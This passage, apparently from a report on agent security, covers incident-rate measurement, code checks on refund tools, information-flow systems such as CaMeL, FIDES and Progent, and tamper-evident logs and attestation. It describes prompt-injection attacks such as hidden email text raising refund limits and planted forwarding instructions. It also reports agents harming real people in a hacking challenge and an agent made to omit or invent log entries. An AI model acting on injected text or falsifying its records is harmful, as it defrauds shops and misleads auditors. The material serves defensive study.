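OpenAI's total gives $R = 19$, and the other four numbers are missing. The 19 reports are consistent with very different incident rates, as two invented examples show. If there were ten million runs and the company found and published every incident, the rate would be about two per million runs. If there were one million runs and only one incident in fifty became public, the rate would be 950 per million. Johnson reports that many of the developers' own researchers say it is possible that hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes occurred over the summer.

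Whether an incident is disclosed depends on more than how the agent behaved. A case is more likely to become public if it affected a well-known victim, left traces on an open website or attracted a journalist. OpenAI published its reports in the autumn, and most concern events in May or June. Its agents may have behaved better afterwards, but staff may equally have searched the older logs first. The company's 19 cases also don't show that its agents are worse than those of a rival that has published none, because the rival may not have looked for any.

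Slides by In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that works with US intelligence agencies, cite an analysis of 169 AI incidents reported in the press between 1988 and 2021, 95% of which involved no attacker. This share of reported incidents does not show that attacks are rare, because successful fraudsters have every reason to keep quiet and nearly all of the incidents predate agents that can send email or move money.

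The one case with a proper denominator is the UK AI Security Institute's hacking challenge, in which agents acted against real people or organisations in ten of 122 runs (8%, with a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 15%). Cai, in *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches*, names the models responsible as Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute could calculate this rate because it knew how many runs it had made and reviewed them. The rate can't be applied to customer service, but it is far more informative about the hacking task than 19 cases are about OpenAI's agents in general.

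### The data a rate would need

A hypothetical supplier runs the refund agent for several hundred shops. In one quarter, the agent handles two million customer emails, each in a separate run. The supplier wants to publish how often the agent issues refunds above $50 without approval and how often its replies disclose a customer's details to the wrong person.

The first is easy because the rule can be checked. The payment provider lists 40,000 refunds above $50, and a short program compares them with the recorded approvals and finds 12 that have none. The rate is three per 10,000 such refunds, or six per million emails, and the supplier should say which denominator it uses.

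No program can reliably recognise every improper disclosure. The supplier's filter flags 600 replies, and staff confirm that 90 of them were leaks. If the supplier stopped there, it would report 45 leaks per million emails. But it also has people read a random sample of 20,000 replies that the filter passed, and they find three more. Scaled up to all the replies that were not flagged, this gives an estimate of

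$$90 + \frac{3}{20{,}000} \times 1{,}999{,}400 \approx 390$$

leaks, or 195 per million. The filter had caught fewer than a quarter of them. With only three leaks in the sample the estimate is rough, and the true total could plausibly lie anywhere between about 150 and 970. At a minute per reply, the sample would take one person about eight weeks to read, which is expensive for a small shop but not for a company that serves several hundred.

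To let others check and compare such rates, the supplier would have to publish at least:

- the number of runs in the period, by agent version and by the tools the agent could use;
- its definition of an incident, including whether 20 false applications by one agent count as one incident or as 20;
- the number of incidents it found, and how it found each one;
- the size of the random sample and the number of incidents in it;
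- the date on which it closed the count, since some incidents come to light months later.

Attacks should be counted separately, because fraudsters reuse whatever works and one quarter's total is a poor guide to the next. The distinction between instructed and uninstructed actions is therefore useful, though hard to apply.

Companies may object that the number of runs is a commercial secret. They could instead show that number to an auditor and publish only the rates and the size of the random sample, so that readers can judge how thoroughly the companies checked.

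## Formal guarantees: what can be ruled out and under which assumptions

The supplier that counted 12 unapproved refunds in a quarter could have prevented all of them with a few lines of ordinary code in front of the payment system. A better model or a good filter would only have lowered the number. The code would have blocked every unapproved refund, however many emails arrived and whoever wrote them.

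This difference matters most under attack, because an attacker can search for whatever a good filter misses. Christodorescu and colleagues suspect that provable defences may be impossible if they rest on a component that is only usually right. A guarantee therefore has to come from a part of the system that works the same way whatever the model outputs.

### The refund rule as a check on the tool call

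Suppose the shop puts its rule inside the refund tool. For a given order, let $R$ be the total already refunded and $A$ the total that staff have approved so far, which is zero if nobody has approved anything. When the model requests a refund of $x$ dollars, the code pays only if

$$R + x \le \max(50, A)$$

and otherwise returns an error message. This wording also settles whether ten $45 refunds on the same order are allowed. They aren't, because $R$ includes the earlier ones.

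A short proof shows that the rule always holds. $R$ starts at zero, which is within the limit. Each payment raises $R$ to $R + x$, but only after the code has checked that $R + x$ is within the limit. A refused request leaves $R$ unchanged. The total refunded on an order therefore stays within the limit after any sequence of requests. The proof does not depend on the model, its prompt or the emails, so it holds even if a fraudster has complete control of the agent.

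The argument does depend on a few other things:

- Every refund goes through this code. If the agent can also issue vouchers or log in to the payment provider's website, the proof doesn't cover money that leaves that way.
- Only staff can change $A$. If the agent fills in an "approved" field from what it reads, the white text in the kettle email can set $A$ to 400.
- The code checks and pays in a single step. Otherwise two requests for $40 that arrive together might both find $R = 0$, and both would go through.
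- The shop is actually running this code, for which an outsider would want separate evidence.

The condition on who can change the approval data is easy to violate by accident. Hong and colleagues illustrate a simple check with an airline agent whose cancellation tool compares a user ID with the ticket owner's ID. In their experiments, the agent supplies the user ID as an extra argument. An attacker who knew the owner's ID could try to get the agent to enter it, and the comparison would then succeed unless another check tied the ID to the person logged in. The code would be safer if it took the ID from the login session, which the model can't alter.

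### How many rules fit in code

A limit on refunds is unusually easy to program. To find out how typical it is, Hong and colleagues judged whether ordinary code could enforce each of the requirements for three agents. They left out sentences that only gave information or that no action by the agent could satisfy.

| Benchmark | Agent | Requirements considered | Enforceable by code |
|---|---|---|---|
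| τ²-Bench | Airline customer service | 51 | 42 |
| CAR-bench | Voice assistant in a car | 18 | 17 |
| MedAgentBench | Medical records assistant | 57 | 34 |

Code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements (74%). Simple checks were enough for 88 of these (95%). The most common was to compare a tool call's arguments with stored data before running it, as the refund check does. The other simple methods were to reject badly formed output, to have the program ask the user for confirmation instead of relying on the model to do so, and to send prewritten replies. The remaining five requirements, all for the medical agent, needed rules about the order of actions or control over where information flows.

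All three are narrow business agents with few tools, and the team chose them because they came with written rules or the team could create some. MedAgentBench had no security rules, so the team had language models generate them, partly from an automated analysis of what could go wrong. The 74% therefore doesn't apply to a general-purpose assistant. It may be a little low for agents like these, since the team counted only checks it knew how to build.

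The requirements that code couldn't enforce were mostly about tone, inventing facts, following a procedure or using common sense. Rewording makes some of them enforceable. For example, the airline agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and deciding what counts as asking takes judgement. Code could instead block the compensation tool until the customer types the word "compensation". That rule is precise, but it would fail a customer who writes "I want my money back".

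The team then ran the agents with and without the checks. In the runs without them, the agents' instructions still included the rules, and the team counted how many tasks included at least one action the checks would have blocked.

| Benchmark and model | Tasks with a violation, no checks | Tasks completed, no checks | Tasks completed, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
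| τ²-Bench, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| CAR-bench, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| MedAgentBench, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| MedAgentBench with hostile users, GPT-5 | 62% | Not measured | Not measured |

Without the checks, the highest violation rate was 78%, for a medical agent that faced hostile users and had only general-purpose tools for sending web requests. With them on, the rate was zero in every case, but this follows from how the checks work and is not an experimental finding.

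The checks didn't make the agents less useful. The improvements on CAR-bench and MedAgentBench are statistically significant, but those on τ²-Bench, which has only 50 tasks, could be chance. Hong and colleagues read the traces and suggest that the improvements come from the error messages. Each message names the rule the blocked agent was about to break, so the agent tries another way and often succeeds, whereas an unblocked agent finishes with the wrong result.

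### Labels that follow the data

The refund check tests only an amount, so it can't stop the agent from sending one customer's address to another customer. Whether an address may appear in an email depends on who receives it, so code that enforces such a rule has to track where the address came from and who may see it.

Information-flow control labels every piece of data with this information and updates the labels as the data moves. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses an integrity label, which marks data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which lists the people who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is trusted only if both pieces are, and only people who may read both pieces may read it. For example, if Ann, Bea and Carl may read one document, and Bea, Carl and Dan may read another,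 only Bea and Carl may read a summary of both.

Two policies then cover many cases. A tool call with serious consequences may run only if everything that led to it is trusted, and a tool may send data only to people on the data's list of readers. *Flowsh* (2026), which introduces a command line for agents with these controls, notes that a designer can also accept either condition instead of requiring both. Data may then go to someone who isn't on the list, but only if no attacker could have influenced the decision to send it.

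The ideal behind this is a property that computer scientists call noninterference. Let $t$ be the trusted input, such as the shop's instructions, let $u$ be the untrusted text, and let $\mathrm{Act}(t,u)$ be the protected actions that the agent takes. Noninterference requires that

$$\mathrm{Act}(t,u) = \mathrm{Act}(t,u') \quad \text{for all } t, u \text{ and } u'.$$

The equation means that rewriting the untrusted text cannot change which protected actions occur. Because a model's choices are partly random, the two sides are probability distributions. Since $u'$ can be any text, the property covers attacks nobody has thought of yet, which no set of test emails can do.

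A language model's output could depend on anything in its input, so the output must carry the most restrictive label of anything the model has read. Once the refund agent opens its first email, every tool call it requests is labelled untrusted, and the policy blocks all refunds, including those that customers are owed. Practical systems therefore keep untrusted text away from the planning model and let a limited amount of it affect the agent's actions.

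### CaMeL, step by step

The best-known of these systems is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL works and then extends it. Suppose a user asks the agent to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and tell him that the meeting is at 3pm.

1. A *privileged* model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program reads the channel, extracts Bob's address and sends him the message.
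2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and makes the tool calls. It fetches the channel's messages and labels them with their source and permitted readers.
3. To find the address, the program calls a *quarantined* model. This model reads the untrusted messages but has no tools, so all it can do is return a value, which the interpreter stores with a label.
4. Before the interpreter sends anything, a policy written as a Python function looks at the tool call, its arguments and their labels, and allows or denies it.

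Suppose an attacker has posted a message in the channel with an instruction to forward the user's files to Eve. Only the quarantined model reads it. The instruction can't add a step to the plan, because the privileged model wrote the plan before anyone opened the channel. But it might get the quarantined model to return Eve's address instead of Bob's, so step 4 is necessary. The shop's policy could, for instance, refuse any message to an address that came from an untrusted source.

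*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) makes the same distinction in general terms. Separating the two models fixes which functions can run, in what order and under what conditions. It doesn't protect the values passed to those functions, or the values that decide whether a condition is met. For example, if a plan contains the line "if the customer reports damage, refund the price", a fraudster can still trigger the refund with a false report.

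Two rival teams have rerun CaMeL on AgentDojo. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of the benchmark's 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 user tasks without attacks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), Garby, Gordon and Sands reran CaMeL three times on each of the 16 tasks in the bank environment.

| | With GPT-5.2 | With MiMo-v2.5 |
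|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, policies off | 32 of 48 | 34 of 48 |
| Tasks completed, policies on | 18 of 48 | 18 of 48 |

Both teams were promoting their own systems, and the SecureClaw team had to adapt CaMeL's code to run it. But they agree that CaMeL is very secure on this benchmark and prevents a lot of useful work. Other designs have the same problem. Garby and colleagues cite TypeGuard, a similar system written in the programming language Haskell, which completed 15 of the 21 tasks in the Slack environment with its policies off but only 8 with them on. CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions.

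Every attack in the completed runs of the bank test failed with the policies on, and only five of 622 succeeded with them off. The policies also reduced the useful work completed by nearly half, but this test understates their benefit. In 97 of the 144 pairs of user task and attack, the attack needs a tool call that would never appear in the plan, so separating the two models is usually enough to stop it without the policies. A real attacker would concentrate on cases like the other 47, where the plan already contains the tool the attack needs.

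Two of the five successes also exposed a way around the separation. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program, with one branch for each tool, that could carry out whatever the file requested. This gave control of the agent back to whoever wrote the file.

### FIDES and Progent

CaMeL's privileged model has to write the plan before it has any information from the data. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the planning model choose each step as it goes. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without reading it. If it needs information about the contents, it can query a quarantined model, which answers in a fixed format, such as yes or no. A single yes or no can't carry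 an instruction, so a policy may let the planner see it.

In the shop, the planner could receive only a yes or no on whether an email reports a broken item, and look up the order if the answer is yes. The white text would never reach the planner, but it could still falsify the answer, and a false "yes" might be worth $38 to a fraudster. Limiting the answer to one bit restricts what an attacker can send to the planner but doesn't reduce the amount of money that depends on the answer.

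In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent without policies, and none succeeded against FIDES with its policies on. (AgentDojo's scorer had counted three, but the team inspected them and judged that they weren't real successes.) Averaged over the four environments, the ordinary agent completed 84% of tasks without policies and 42% with them, while FIDES completed 50% with them. FIDES therefore recovered some of the usefulness lost to the policies, and it recovered more with o1, a stronger model.

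Two details of the test limit how far its results apply to a real shop. The team marked a data field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. A shop doesn't know in advance where attacks will arrive, so it would have to distrust more fields and probably get less work done. The tested version also left out the fixed answer formats, because few AgentDojo tasks needed them.

Progent takes a different approach. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, don't label data at all, and instead restrict the agent to the tool calls that its current task requires. A language model reads the user's request and writes a policy, which is a list of rules about tools and their arguments. As the agent learns more, the model may propose a new policy. Let $A(P)$ be the set of tool calls that policy $P$ allows. Progent adopts the new policy $P'$ automatically only if

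$$A(P') \subseteq A(P),$$

that is, if it allows nothing that the old one forbade. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true, looks for a tool call that $P'$ allows and $P$ doesn't. If there is one, the change needs approval.

For the shop, the first policy might allow refunds of up to $50 on any order. After the agent looks up the kettle, the model proposes to allow only a $38 refund on that order, and Progent accepts this without human approval. If the white text then causes the model to propose a limit of $400, the solver detects the increase and Progent requires a person to approve it. The agent's permissions can't grow without this approval, even if an attacker has manipulated the model that writes the policies. But that model also writes the first policy, and nothing guarantees that the first policy isn't too permissive.

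On AgentDojo, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% with little change in usefulness. For this test, the team simulated a careless user by automatically approving every request. When people reviewed each policy, the rate fell to zero. In the SecureClaw comparison, 20 more attacks succeeded against Progent than against SecureClaw, so Progent's rate in that test was at least 3.2%. The adapted setup may explain the higher rate, but the result suggests that a shop shouldn't expect exactly 1.0%.

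### Proofs that a computer has checked

CaMeL came without a proof that its labels work, and its creators named formalisation as an important next step. Garby and colleagues found gaps that a proof would have exposed. In one example, an agent must not reveal whether an account balance is above a threshold. A program sets a public variable to "rich", then changes it to "not rich" if the balance is low. If the balance is high, the second step doesn't run, so CaMeL never marks the variable as secret. The variable now contains the answer but is still labelled public, and the program can use it to decide whether the agent sends an email. An honest planner would be unlikely to write such a program by accident, so this is more a gap in the guarantee than an easy attack.

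To close such holes, the team designed LLMbda, a small programming language in which every value has a label and every operation updates it. They proved that secrets don't affect public outputs, except possibly through whether the program finishes. This form of noninterference holds for all programs in the language, including those a model writes during the task. They checked the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step.

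The main idea of the proof is fairly simple. Take two runs that differ only in their secrets, and let $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ be the probabilities of each public result. Then imagine a modified way of running the program that replaces any computation with a dummy value as soon as a secret affects it. The modified version gives the same probabilities, $\omega$, for both runs, because it never uses the secrets. The team proved that it also makes every public result at least as likely as the original does:

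$$\mu_0 \le \omega \quad \text{and} \quad \mu_1 \le \omega.$$

The probabilities in $\omega$ add up to at most 1. If both original runs always finish, those in $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ add up to exactly 1, so all three distributions are identical. An observer who sees only the public results therefore can't tell the two runs apart.

The team also built an agent in this language and tested it on AgentDojo's bank tasks. With GPT-5.2, it completed 36 of 48, about as many as CaMeL did with its policies off. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacked runs succeeded. The agent stays useful because its plan can *endorse* untrusted data, or explicitly mark it as trusted. The model chooses what to endorse before it sees any outside data, and the proof shows that endorsement can't be used to leak secrets. However, endorsement can still let an attacker influence payments. In both successful attacks, the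 user had asked the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file.

A proof is about a mathematical model, and someone has to check that the model matches the software. *PerMIT* (2026) presents Lean theorems about an agent's long-term memory, but acknowledges that no computer has checked whether the Lean model matches the system the paper describes. The LLMbda team reduced this gap by proving theorems about the program that calls the language model. However, the bank they used was simulated inside that program, and the theorems don't extend to a real payment provider.

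Two papers from November 2026, *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* and *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*, use a definition of security that fits the refund agent better than strict noninterference. They compare the real agent with an imaginary reference agent that reads the same kinds of email but always follows its plan. Both agents work under the same monitor, a program that allows or denies each request. Roughly, the real agent is secure if an attacker can't achieve anything with it that they couldn't achieve with the reference agent. A refund for a broken kettle is then acceptable, because the reference agent would pay it too. One of the proofs holds only if the monitor denies the dangerous requests whenever untrusted text has entered the agent's context. The monitor therefore has to cover every route by which such text can get in.

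All of these methods block bad actions, but some rules require an action, such as replying to every complaint, and no check on a single tool call can enforce them. Nikolaou and colleagues extend CaMeL with a model checker, a program that explores every path a plan could take before any tool runs. In their example from a security team, an agent that opens an incident ticket must eventually close it, and must have approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. If a path breaks a rule, the model checker returns it, and the privileged model uses it to repair the plan. To keep the analysis finite, the system assumes that a loop may repeat any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

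### Bad rules and permitted harm

Every guarantee described here is relative to a policy. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that FIDES requires people to assign policies to tools and their outputs by hand. If the shop labels its product catalogue as trusted and forgets that suppliers can edit the descriptions, a supplier's hidden instructions will be labelled trusted too. Progent automates this work, but the quality of the policy then depends on a language model. Hong and colleagues would reply that a business agent has few enough tools for someone to write down all its rules, which is plausible for refunds. A developer could start by listing every tool through which the agent can move money or send data.

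A correct policy still permits some harm. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within what the task requires, such as tricking a shopping agent into preferring the attacker's product over other valid choices. The payment-file attack that succeeded against the LLMbda agent is similar. Garby and colleagues report that CaMeL's creators also encountered this attack and placed it outside their threat model. They see it as a limit of information-flow control in general, because telling a fraudulent bill from a real one requires understanding what the bill says.

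The shop can at least limit its losses. With 1,000 emails a day and a $50 limit on each order, fraudsters could in theory take $50,000 a day without breaking the rule. A second check that stops all automatic refunds after $2,000 a day would cap the daily loss at $2,000, even if every email were fraudulent. But attackers could trigger the check to stop honest customers from getting refunds, so the shop would need someone available to handle refunds by hand.

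### Misleading text and tired approvers

Checks on tool calls don't cover what the agent tells people. Costa and colleagues give the example of an agent that summarises three emails and sends the summary to a colleague. An attacker who wrote one of the emails could make the quarantined model produce an empty summary. The agent would still call the right tool with the right recipient, so the basic policy would allow it. A stricter policy could require the text to be trusted, but it would then forbid any summary of outside email. Shi and colleagues also leave attacks on text outputs to other defences.

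In the shop, the most dangerous text would be a request for approval. The agent could write to the manager, "Customer was promised $400 by head office, please confirm," and the manager could approve the theft even though the check in the payment code works perfectly. The shop could prevent this by having ordinary code write the request from the order database, with the price of the kettle next to the amount requested. This applies the prewritten reply from Hong and colleagues' list of simple checks to messages for staff instead of customers.

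People also stop reading approval requests when there are too many. Costa and colleagues mention this fatigue as a weakness of defences that rely on a person to confirm actions. Shi and colleagues answer that only 6% of Progent's policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval, and that users can set rules to approve harmless kinds automatically. Whether 6% is low depends on how many updates the agent makes. At 2,000 updates a day, a person would have to review 120 requests, which would take an hour at 30 seconds each.

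A better answer is the 1.0% attack success rate, measured with a simulated user who approved everything. But those attacks came from a fixed set, and an attacker who knew that the manager always clicks "yes" would target the approval step. The Progent paper does test an adaptive attack that exploits users' mistakes, and reports that Progent still reduced the success rate substantially.

### Side channels

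FIDES tracks data that moves directly from one place to another, but an agent can also reveal a secret without sending it. Someone who can see which tools the agent calls may be able to work out what it read, and the timing and size of network messages can also give information away. Costa and colleagues deliberately leave these channels out. To close them, the agent would have to stop using almost all tools with publicly visible effects after reading anything confidential. They note that web browsers and Android privacy tools have made the same compromise.

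Small leaks can add up if an attacker can repeat them. CaMeL retries a failed plan, and Garby and colleagues show that whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit about a secret. The retry loop is outside the part of the program that tracks labels, so nothing limits how many bits get out. A 16-digit number contains about 53 bits ($\log_2 10^{16} \approx 53.2$), so 54 yes-or-no answers would be enough to reveal it. For the refund agent, this matters much less than false complaints, which are easier to write and earn an attacker more money. It would matter more for an agent with access to medical records or passwords.

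### Agents that can do anything

Guarantees are hardest for the agents with the widest range of tasks. Chen and colleagues argue that nobody can fully specify acceptable behaviour in advance for an agent that assembles its plans as it works, and that no analysis before release can rule out every unsafe combination of tools and inputs. Agents that operate a screen are also harder to check, because a click has only a position and its meaning depends on what is on the screen. With a refund tool, by comparison, code can check the amount and the order number.

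One way around this is to check actions at a point where their meaning is visible. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a system for browser agents that applies its policies to the web requests that clicks produce, rather than to the clicks themselves. A request to a payment site, unlike a click, contains an amount. The method needs website operators to cooperate, because they know what each request does.

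Other designers accept the loss of generality. Simon Willison, a software developer who proposed the split between a privileged and a quarantined model in 2023, quotes a 2025 paper on secure designs for agents, whose patterns "explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks". Its researchers consider that loss worthwhile. The shop can easily accept it because it only wanted its agent to handle refunds. Someone who wants a personal assistant for whatever comes up would lose the main reason to have one. If they keep the flexibility, each new request needs a new policy, probably written by a language model, and code can then guarantee only that the agent obeys whatever policy the model wrote.

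## Evidence that outsiders can check: attestation, audits and assurance cases

Suppose the shop puts the refund check in front of its payment system and tells an insurer that the agent never refunds more than $50 on an order without staff approval. The insurer can't see the shop's servers and has only the documents the shop gave it.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, calls a claim about an AI agent auditable if it specifies four things before anyone opens the records: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed to settle it and who writes them, and a rule for reaching a verdict. Unlike "Our agent is safe", the claim "Every refund the agent made in March complied with version 3 of the refund rule" could meet this definition, with the payment provider's list of refunds and the staff system's list of approvals as the records.

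One $400 refund with no approval would contradict the claim, provided the list of approvals is complete. To support the claim, an auditor has to account for every refund in March. If a record is missing, the auditor may have to conclude that the claim can't be decided. In that case, Zhao asks the auditor to name the record that would have settled it.

### Logs that reveal tampering

The shop could edit its log before the auditor arrives. A tamper-evident log makes such edits visible with a hash function $H$, which turns data of any length into a short code. The code for each entry $e_i$ also depends on the code before it:

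$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i).$$

In a toy version, $H$ multiplies the previous code by 7, adds the refund in dollars and keeps the last three digits. The starting code is $h_0 = 0$, and the agent makes refunds of $38, $400 and $22.

| Refund | Code in the original log | Code if someone changes $400 to $40 | Code if the $400 was never logged |
|---|---|---|---|
| $38 | 038 | 038 | 038 |
| $400 | 666 | 306 | No entry |
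| $22 | 684 | 164 | 288 |

If a clerk changes $400 to $40 but leaves the codes alone, an auditor who recalculates them gets 306 where the log has 666. A more careful clerk would also replace the codes from that point on, making the log consistent again. The auditor could then detect the change only with a copy of the original last code, 684. *aiAuthZ* (2026), an authorisation system for agents, has the same limit, so it lets operators store a copy of the latest code, called an anchor, somewhere they can't alter it.

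Checking the codes can't catch the case in the last column, where the $400 refund was never logged. That log is identical to the log of an honest shop that made only two refunds, and every code in it is correct.

The toy function is also easy to cheat, since changing $400 to $1,400 leaves all the codes the same. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two entries with the same code.

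*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes one such log, which adds a median of only 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event and posts an anchor to a public blockchain after every 100 events. The anchoring costs $2.30 per 100,000 events, or about 18 cents a day for a shop with 1,000 emails a day and eight events per email. The recorder detected every edit, deletion and reordering in the paper's tests. The paper explicitly does not guarantee that every event reaches the recorder, and an attacker who takes over the machine can still write false new entries.

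*aiAuthZ* lets the shop delete customers' data while keeping a permanent log. It calculates its codes from digests of the content, so the chain can still be verified after the shop erases an old email.

### A second record that the agent doesn't write

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested whether a hash chain exposes a false log when the program writing the log is dishonest. They made Aider, a coding agent, leave a reply out of its record in 14 runs and add an invented sentence in another 14. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs. They also audited 16 agent frameworks and found that none keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the framework.

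Records can be incomplete even when nobody is dishonest. SWE-agent, another coding agent, rejects a reply that contains several tool calls and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. Its records were missing tool calls in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, for this or a similar reason. The team noticed only because it had kept a separate record.

Careful reading doesn't reliably reveal which records have been altered. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the records that researchers had altered and 5% of the unaltered ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85% of the altered records but also 42% of the unaltered ones. Human readers, three per record, flagged 37% of the altered records by majority vote.

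To solve this, the team kept a ledger outside the agent's control that recorded the agent's messages to and from the model, the programs it ran and the files it changed. Anything in the ledger that is missing from the agent's own record is an omission, and anything that appears only in the agent's record is probably an invention. Using rules fixed in advance, the team compared the two and found 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The operator could in principle forge the ledger too, but the model provider keeps its own copies of the calls. All 708 copies that the team retrieved matched the ledger exactly.

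Zhao proves that some second record is necessary. If the agent could make a forbidden refund without changing any record outside the shop's control, a month with one unlogged $400 refund would leave the same evidence as a month with no forbidden refunds. An auditor who accepted the shop's claim for the month without forbidden refunds would also have to accept it for the other month, when it is false.

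The shop can already check refunds against the payment provider's list, but it also needs a second record for approvals. In Zhao's constructed example, an email agent's log contains a user's confirmation in the chat window, but the server that issues permissions has no matching approval, so the email counts as a violation. The shop's auditor should likewise ignore an "approved by manager" note if the agent wrote it and no other record confirms it.

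### Attestation: which software ran

The insurer also needs to know that the shop is running the refund check it published. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the computer's own operating system and administrators. It can produce an attestation, which is signed evidence of the software inside it. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, used one to show that an agent's answers had passed through a particular guardrail. Their procedure, applied to the refund check, would be:

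1. The shop publishes the source code of the check and loads the program into an enclave.
2. The enclave measures the program by calculating a hash of it, $m$.
3. When the agent requests a refund $x$ and the check gives a result $r$, the program calculates $d = \mathrm{Hash}(x, r)$. The platform signs $m$ and $d$ together, with a key the shop can't extract.
4. The insurer builds the program from the published source, calculates its hash and compares it with $m$. It also recalculates $d$ and verifies the signature with the platform's public certificate.

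The enclave measures the guardrail before loading the rest of the agent, so the shop can keep its prompts secret. Verification failed every time the team altered the guardrail's code, the attestation or the agent's answer.

Jin and colleagues tested this with OpenClaw agents on Amazon's cloud. Guardrails and answers took 34% longer on average. Producing an attestation took about 98 milliseconds, and verifying one took 5. The machine cost 19 cents an hour, 18 times as much as the smallest ordinary machine that could run the agent, but still less than $5 a day.

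An attestation proves that a guardrail ran, but not that it works. Llama Guard 3, one of the guardrails in these experiments, recognised only 54% of unsafe content, and the unsafe answers it passed would still have had valid attestations. A dishonest developer can also study an open-source guardrail to find out what gets past it. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against advertising their method as proof of safety. The refund check is harder to get around because it only does arithmetic, but if someone had typed $500 instead of $50 in the shop's rule, the attestation would still be valid even though the rule was wrong.

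*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a successful verification as evidence that a system was *launched* with the approved software on genuine hardware. An attacker who exploits a bug after the launch may not change the measurement. The insurer also has to trust the hardware maker, and researchers have found ways to attack several of these enclaves. The attested check also has to be the only program with the key to the payment account, because otherwise the shop could attest one program and pay through another.

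An attestation can cover more than a guardrail. Omega, a system that Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025) describe in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, also attests the model and the platform underneath it. Attestation took 8.3 seconds for the platform, 15.6 for the model and 1.6 for the agent, plus about 0.2 seconds for each request and its result. The system can reuse most of these attestations. The timings come from a prototype that lacked the planned isolation between agents and the secure start-up procedure, so it did not yet offer Omega's full guarantee. *EnclaveX* (2026) attests a processor, a graphics chip and an application in about 1.2 seconds, which suggests that the time depends heavily on the set-up.

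The shop would face a more basic obstacle because it rents its model from another company. It could attest the code that calls the model, but not the model itself unless the provider offers its own attestation.

*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes to attest an agent's behaviour instead of its code, by certifying that its observed actions stayed within limits derived from the job it was authorised to do. This is closer to what an insurer wants to know, but the evidence is only as reliable as the limits and the record of the actions.

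### Attested test results

Enclaves can also help when a developer won't reveal its model and a tester won't reveal its questions. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) load both into an enclave, which runs the test and signs the score along with hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. The signed result goes into a public log. A customer can then ask a service for an attestation that it is running the model that was tested.

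Schnabl and colleagues tried this on a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, with 500 questions from each of three benchmarks. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave and $0.12 on an ordinary graphics chip, or about 48 times as much. The figure of 21.7 in the paper's introduction compares a plain processor without an enclave with a graphics chip. The enclave was also about 110 times slower, and the team had to compress the model to fit, which probably explains part of its lower accuracy. They expect the extra cost to fall to about five times with graphics chips that support enclaves.

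This method would suit the attack collections that competition organisers keep secret. A customer could learn how an agent scored against Gray Swan's withheld attacks, and be sure which agent was tested, without seeing the attacks. The method would not fix a bad benchmark. An agent that does nothing would still get a signed score of 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks.

Chen and colleagues found that agent security research has made little use of attestation, although the underlying technology is mature. According to *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026), the Internet Engineering Task Force published a general architecture for attestation in 2023 and a token format in 2025, but its formats for reporting verification results were still drafts in May 2026.

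### Cryptographic proofs of model computation

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a hardware maker. It lets a company convince anyone that it ran a stated computation correctly, without revealing private data such as the model's weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains how this works for a language model.

The company first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the model's weights so that it can't swap them later. It then rewrites the model's calculations as equations in whole numbers. Most of the computation in a language model is matrix multiplication, in which each result is a long sum. A method called sumcheck verifies a sum of $2^n$ terms in $n$ rounds, so a sum of about a million terms ($2^{20}$) takes 20 rounds. In each round, the verifier sends a random number and the company must give an answer consistent with its earlier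 ones, which is almost impossible if the claimed sum is false. For functions that are hard to write as sums, the company proves that every pair of input and output appears in an agreed table.

Checking a proof takes seconds at most, but producing one is slow. A system called zkLLM needed 803 seconds to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed 2,048 tokens. The refund agent calls its model four times per email, with roughly 2,000 tokens per call, so proving one $38 refund at that speed would take nearly an hour.

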